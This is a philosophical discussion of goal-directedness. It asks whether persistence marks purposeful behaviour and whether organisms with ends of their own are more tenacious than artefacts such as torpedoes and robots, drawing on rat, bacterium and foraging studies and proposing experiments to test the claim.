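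Lee and McShea would object to the threshold. They complain that philosophers treat goal-directedness as either present or absent, when everyday cases such as moths flying toward a light or people driving home from work seem to vary in degree. But in their own experiment, the man searching for heat became more persistent once he could feel it, even though his purpose could have stayed the same throughout.

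Sometimes more tenacity counts against purpose. Barandiaran and Rama doubt that an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal if the agent carries on after achieving it. One of their examples is a man who compulsively rechecks a locked door, although he learns nothing new.

Okasha separates the debate about cybernetics from one in cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, over whether nonhuman animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior". A standard test in experimental psychology is to make the goal worthless to the animal and see whether it keeps pursuing it. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported training hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then making some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, with no pellets coming out, those that had been made ill pressed less than rats that had no reason to avoid the pellets.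 In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the pellets had made them ill. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it drops once the pellets lose their value, and a habit if it continues.

This result is compatible with A, because the rats that kept pressing were persisting in a movement, not toward the pellets. But an experimenter who only made the lever stiffer would have learned how hard each rat would press, and might have judged the rats with the habit more purposeful. Finding out what an animal is persisting toward also requires changing how much it values the end.

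### Five cases

B predicts that ends of a system's own go with greater tenacity. The table sets out five cases.

| Case | Whose end | Tenacity |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Derived from its makers and crew | High until the fuel runs out |
| Homeostat | Derived, since Ashby set its limits | High, even after someone reverses a connection |
| Bacterium swimming toward sugar | Its own, according to enactivists | Slight over half a second, considerable over an hour |
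| Animal leaving a poor feeding patch | Its own | Low toward the patch, high toward food |
| Person who dies for a cause | Her own | As high as it can be |

A steering engine with a gain of 0.1 would be the remaining case, because its end is derived and it hardly resists disturbance. So ends of either kind can go with high or low tenacity, which refutes the claim that anything with ends of its own is more tenacious than anything without them. B could still be true as a tendency, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do.

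According to Thompson (2011), a philosopher in the enactive tradition, bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less. He thinks this end is their own only if they also have adaptivity, which Di Paolo describes in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* as having many layers.

*E. coli*, however, sometimes swims toward chemicals that do it no good. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants almost unable to use the sugar galactose still swam toward it. The bacteria that Lee and McShea scored at 0.04 were swimming toward a chemical they could not eat. In both cases the receptors responded to a substance whether or not it fed the cell. A supporter of B can answer that the cell has to make its receptors and motors, and would lose them if it starved. That is true, but it shows only that the cell must maintain itself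 to be able to swim, not that it persists more than a machine with equally good receptors and motors would.

Foraging shows that tenacity depends on which end we measure, since an animal that leaves a patch gives up on the food there in order to go on eating. Suppose a bird finds 12 berries in its first minute at a bush, then 8, 5, 3 and 2 in the next four. If the next bush is a minute's flight away, the bird does best to leave after two minutes, because it then gets 20 berries every three minutes, or 6.7 a minute. If the next bush is eight minutes away, it does best to stay for four minutes, which gives it 28 berries every twelve minutes, or 2.3 a minute. The ecologist Eric Charnov published the general rule in 1976, which is that an animal does best to leave a patch when the yield there falls to the average for the whole environment. A bird that follows the rule stays twice as long at the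 isolated bush, though it is no hungrier and the berries are no better.

People who die for a cause seem to support B most clearly. During the siege of Leningrad, several botanists at the Institute of Plant Industry starved to death while protecting a collection of seeds and tubers, much of which they could have eaten. Like Archimedes with his diagram, they held to an end that did not help them survive. But if an end is one's own because it serves survival, this case counts against B, since survival cannot explain their tenacity.

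If the botanists were preserving an identity made up of their habits and commitments, as Barandiaran and Rama would say, B fits the case. But we need a way to tell how deeply an end belongs to someone's identity besides seeing what she will endure for it. If her endurance is our only evidence, B amounts to the claim that people are most tenacious about the ends they hold most tenaciously, which is circular in the same way as the explanation Molière mocked.

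### What a goal's origin can still explain

One can also argue for the opposite of B, that having ends of its own may make an animal less tenacious about any particular one of them. A torpedo is not meant to come back, so its designers can let it use all its fuel on a single end. An animal has to eat, keep warm, avoid predators and perhaps breed, all from one supply of energy. If it used all its energy on one of these, it would fail at the others. Lee and McShea likewise ask whether natural selection might sometimes act against persistence, perhaps because of the computation it requires. Whether the argument holds in general is an empirical question, but it is at least as plausible as B.

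The origin of a goal can still explain which goal a system has. A feedback loop resists disturbance equally well at any set point, so it does not explain why the set point is 20°C and not 27°C. We have to look at the householder for that or, in an animal, at what keeps it alive.

Hill and colleagues describe a case in which an animal's own condition seems to change its goal. The worm *C. elegans* lives on rotting food among bacteria, some of which it eats and some of which infect it. Certain harmful bacteria smell like food, so worms approach them at first, but after some experience of these bacteria they learn to avoid the smell. The smell itself hasn't changed, so the harm explains why a worm changes direction, though it may swim away as persistently as it once approached.

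The origin of a system's goals can also explain how it trades them off against one another. Barandiaran and Rama remark that a person who wants ginger ale may not be willing to wait three hours for it. Every such limit involves comparing one goal with another. If a delivery robot has to choose between arriving late and risking damage to a parcel, its programmer has decided how much delay is acceptable to protect the parcel. In an animal, the comparison has a basis in the body, because energy used in a chase is no longer available to keep the animal warm. Natural selection may have produced a trade-off that is bad for the individual, as it has for the male *Antechinus*, but evolution and metabolism together still explain the trade-off better than any fact about persistence does.

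The same is true of stopping. The signals that end a meal make sense because too much food harms the animal. Hill and colleagues report that in monkeys, certain dopamine neurons become less active when a signal that used to predict fruit juice is not followed by any. They think animals use such mechanisms to unlearn a signal that no longer leads to food, so that they gradually stop responding to it. We explain the monkey's stopping by what the monkey needs, but if an engineer built a similar mechanism into a robot, we would explain the robot's stopping by what the engineer wanted.

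Barandiaran and Rama add that when an agent gives up on a goal, the failure has effects, such as frustration, regret or relief, that alter what it pursues next. A machine may only record "failed" and halt. Two systems could therefore try equally hard for equally long and still differ in what happens after they stop.

### Whether a behaviour has a goal and whose goal it is

One could combine the two traditions by using persistence to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed and grounding to decide whose goal it is. Barandiaran and Rama come close to this position. They allow that artefacts may be goal-directed, in the sense of following paths toward ends that a designer or user assigns, but they reserve "purposeful" for agents that maintain themselves.

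This explains why the two sides often misunderstand each other about the torpedo. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow asked whether its behaviour was directed at the ship, and it was. Jonas asked whose purpose it carried out, and answered that it was the crew's. Both answers can be right. The two sides can also agree about other cases. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, "whether it be born of still another cat or synthesized in a laboratory". A cat made in a laboratory would get hungry and have to feed itself, so its purposes would be its own on Barandiaran and Rama's account too. A definition that tied purposes to a history of natural selection might not count the cat as having purposes of its own.

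The position also applies to self-sacrifice. Hill and colleagues note that not every goal prolongs the individual's life, and suggest that self-sacrifice might help a colony survive. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies. The attack is goal-directed by any test of persistence, since bees follow an intruder that runs. Whether the goal is the bee's or the colony's depends on which of them we count as maintaining itself. Biologists could disagree about that and still agree that the bee was trying to sting.

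The two questions can be kept apart even if a goal has several owners or sources, or no owner at all. The Leningrad botanists took up an aim that their institute's founder, Nikolai Vavilov, had set, and it became theirs as well as his. A torpedo's goal never becomes its own in this way. A torpedo that came together by accident would still be directed at ships, but on this view its goal would belong to nobody, which sounds odd but may be the most accurate description.

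The half about persistence is the weak point. The ball in the bowl persists without being directed at anything in the sense most people intend, while the knight who looks for the Grail has a goal but can't make measurable progress toward it. So persistence alone cannot settle whether behaviour is goal-directed. It is good evidence when the disturbances are varied, a separate mechanism makes the correction, and the system stops once the end has lost its worth. With that amendment, the middle position is more defensible than A and less speculative than B, because it assumes neither that persistence is all there is to purpose nor that a system tries harder for ends of its own.

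### What would count as evidence for B

The five cases in the table cannot test B, because they differ in almost everything. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues expected that a robot built to behave roughly like an animal would move much faster and more powerfully than the animal but have only rudimentary learning and memory. If such a robot outlasted a fox, we would not know whether the cause was its motors or the source of its goal. A fair comparison has to hold skill, energy and environment equal and vary only whether the end is the system's own.

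To be equal, environments must match in how much each subject can learn about where the goal is and how hard it is to get there, but they need not be physically identical. Lee and McShea ask whether a hungry dog is more persistent than a hungry person in seeking food, and a maze that smells of meat would favour the dog. The surroundings can also hide a disposition completely. In an example Tugby discusses, a pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent it. Likewise, a very tenacious animal in a strong enough cage would show no sign of its tenacity.

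Lee and McShea's measure would also need adjusting. It assumes that the system's tendencies stay the same along the way, but a stake in the outcome would presumably work by changing them, as when an animal grows hungrier. An experimenter could take scores over short periods or, better, strengthen an obstacle until the system stops and record how strong the obstacle was at that point.

An experiment with robots shows what else has to be equal. Three groups of robots have the same parts, and each robot looks for a lamp. It does this with a device like the homeostat's, which changes its connections at random until some signal returns to within its limits.

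1. In the first group, a robot charges its battery only at the lamp, and a low battery triggers the changes.
2. Each robot in the second group receives the same charge at the same moments as a partner in the first group, wherever it happens to be.
3. The robots in the third group also receive their partners' charge, but distance from the lamp triggers their changes, because an engineer has wired them that way.

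The robots that charge at the lamp will probably become better at reaching it than those that receive power wherever they are, because their connections stop changing when they have found a way to the lamp, whereas the connections of a robot in the second group stop changing when its partner has found one. This difference alone would not show that a stake makes a system tenacious, because the robots that an engineer wired to respond to distance may do just as well. If they do, the improvement came from the link between the result and the search, whatever the reason for the link. B would gain support only if the robots that depend on the lamp also outlasted the engineer-wired robots once both had become equally skilled.

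Bich and Arnellos would object that these robots make none of their own parts. Bacteria, which do make their own parts, allow a test of part of B. Experimenters could put *E. coli* of a single strain in two channels, one with a gradient of aspartate, which the cells can use, and the other with a gradient of MeAsp, which they cannot. They would adjust the concentrations so that the receptors responded equally, and supply the same plentiful food throughout both channels so that the cells had equal energy for swimming. If the cells were more persistent toward aspartate, its usefulness to them would seem to contribute to their persistence, in addition to the mechanism that detects it.

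Such an effect might be small, but it would be measurable. Suppose persistence rose from 0.04 to 0.06, meaning the share of good moves rose from 52 to 53 per cent. If the moves are independent, that difference would be three times its standard error with about 45,000 moves in each gradient, and Lee and McShea's recordings contained several times as many.

Barandiaran and Rama suggest a different sign, pink noise, which they expect to find in behaviour with purposes of its own. Pink noise is a pattern of fluctuation in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones, in inverse proportion to their frequency. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't assume that agents with ends of their own try harder. But pink noise also occurs in resistors and vacuum tubes, so it could at most support a conclusion that also rested on other evidence.
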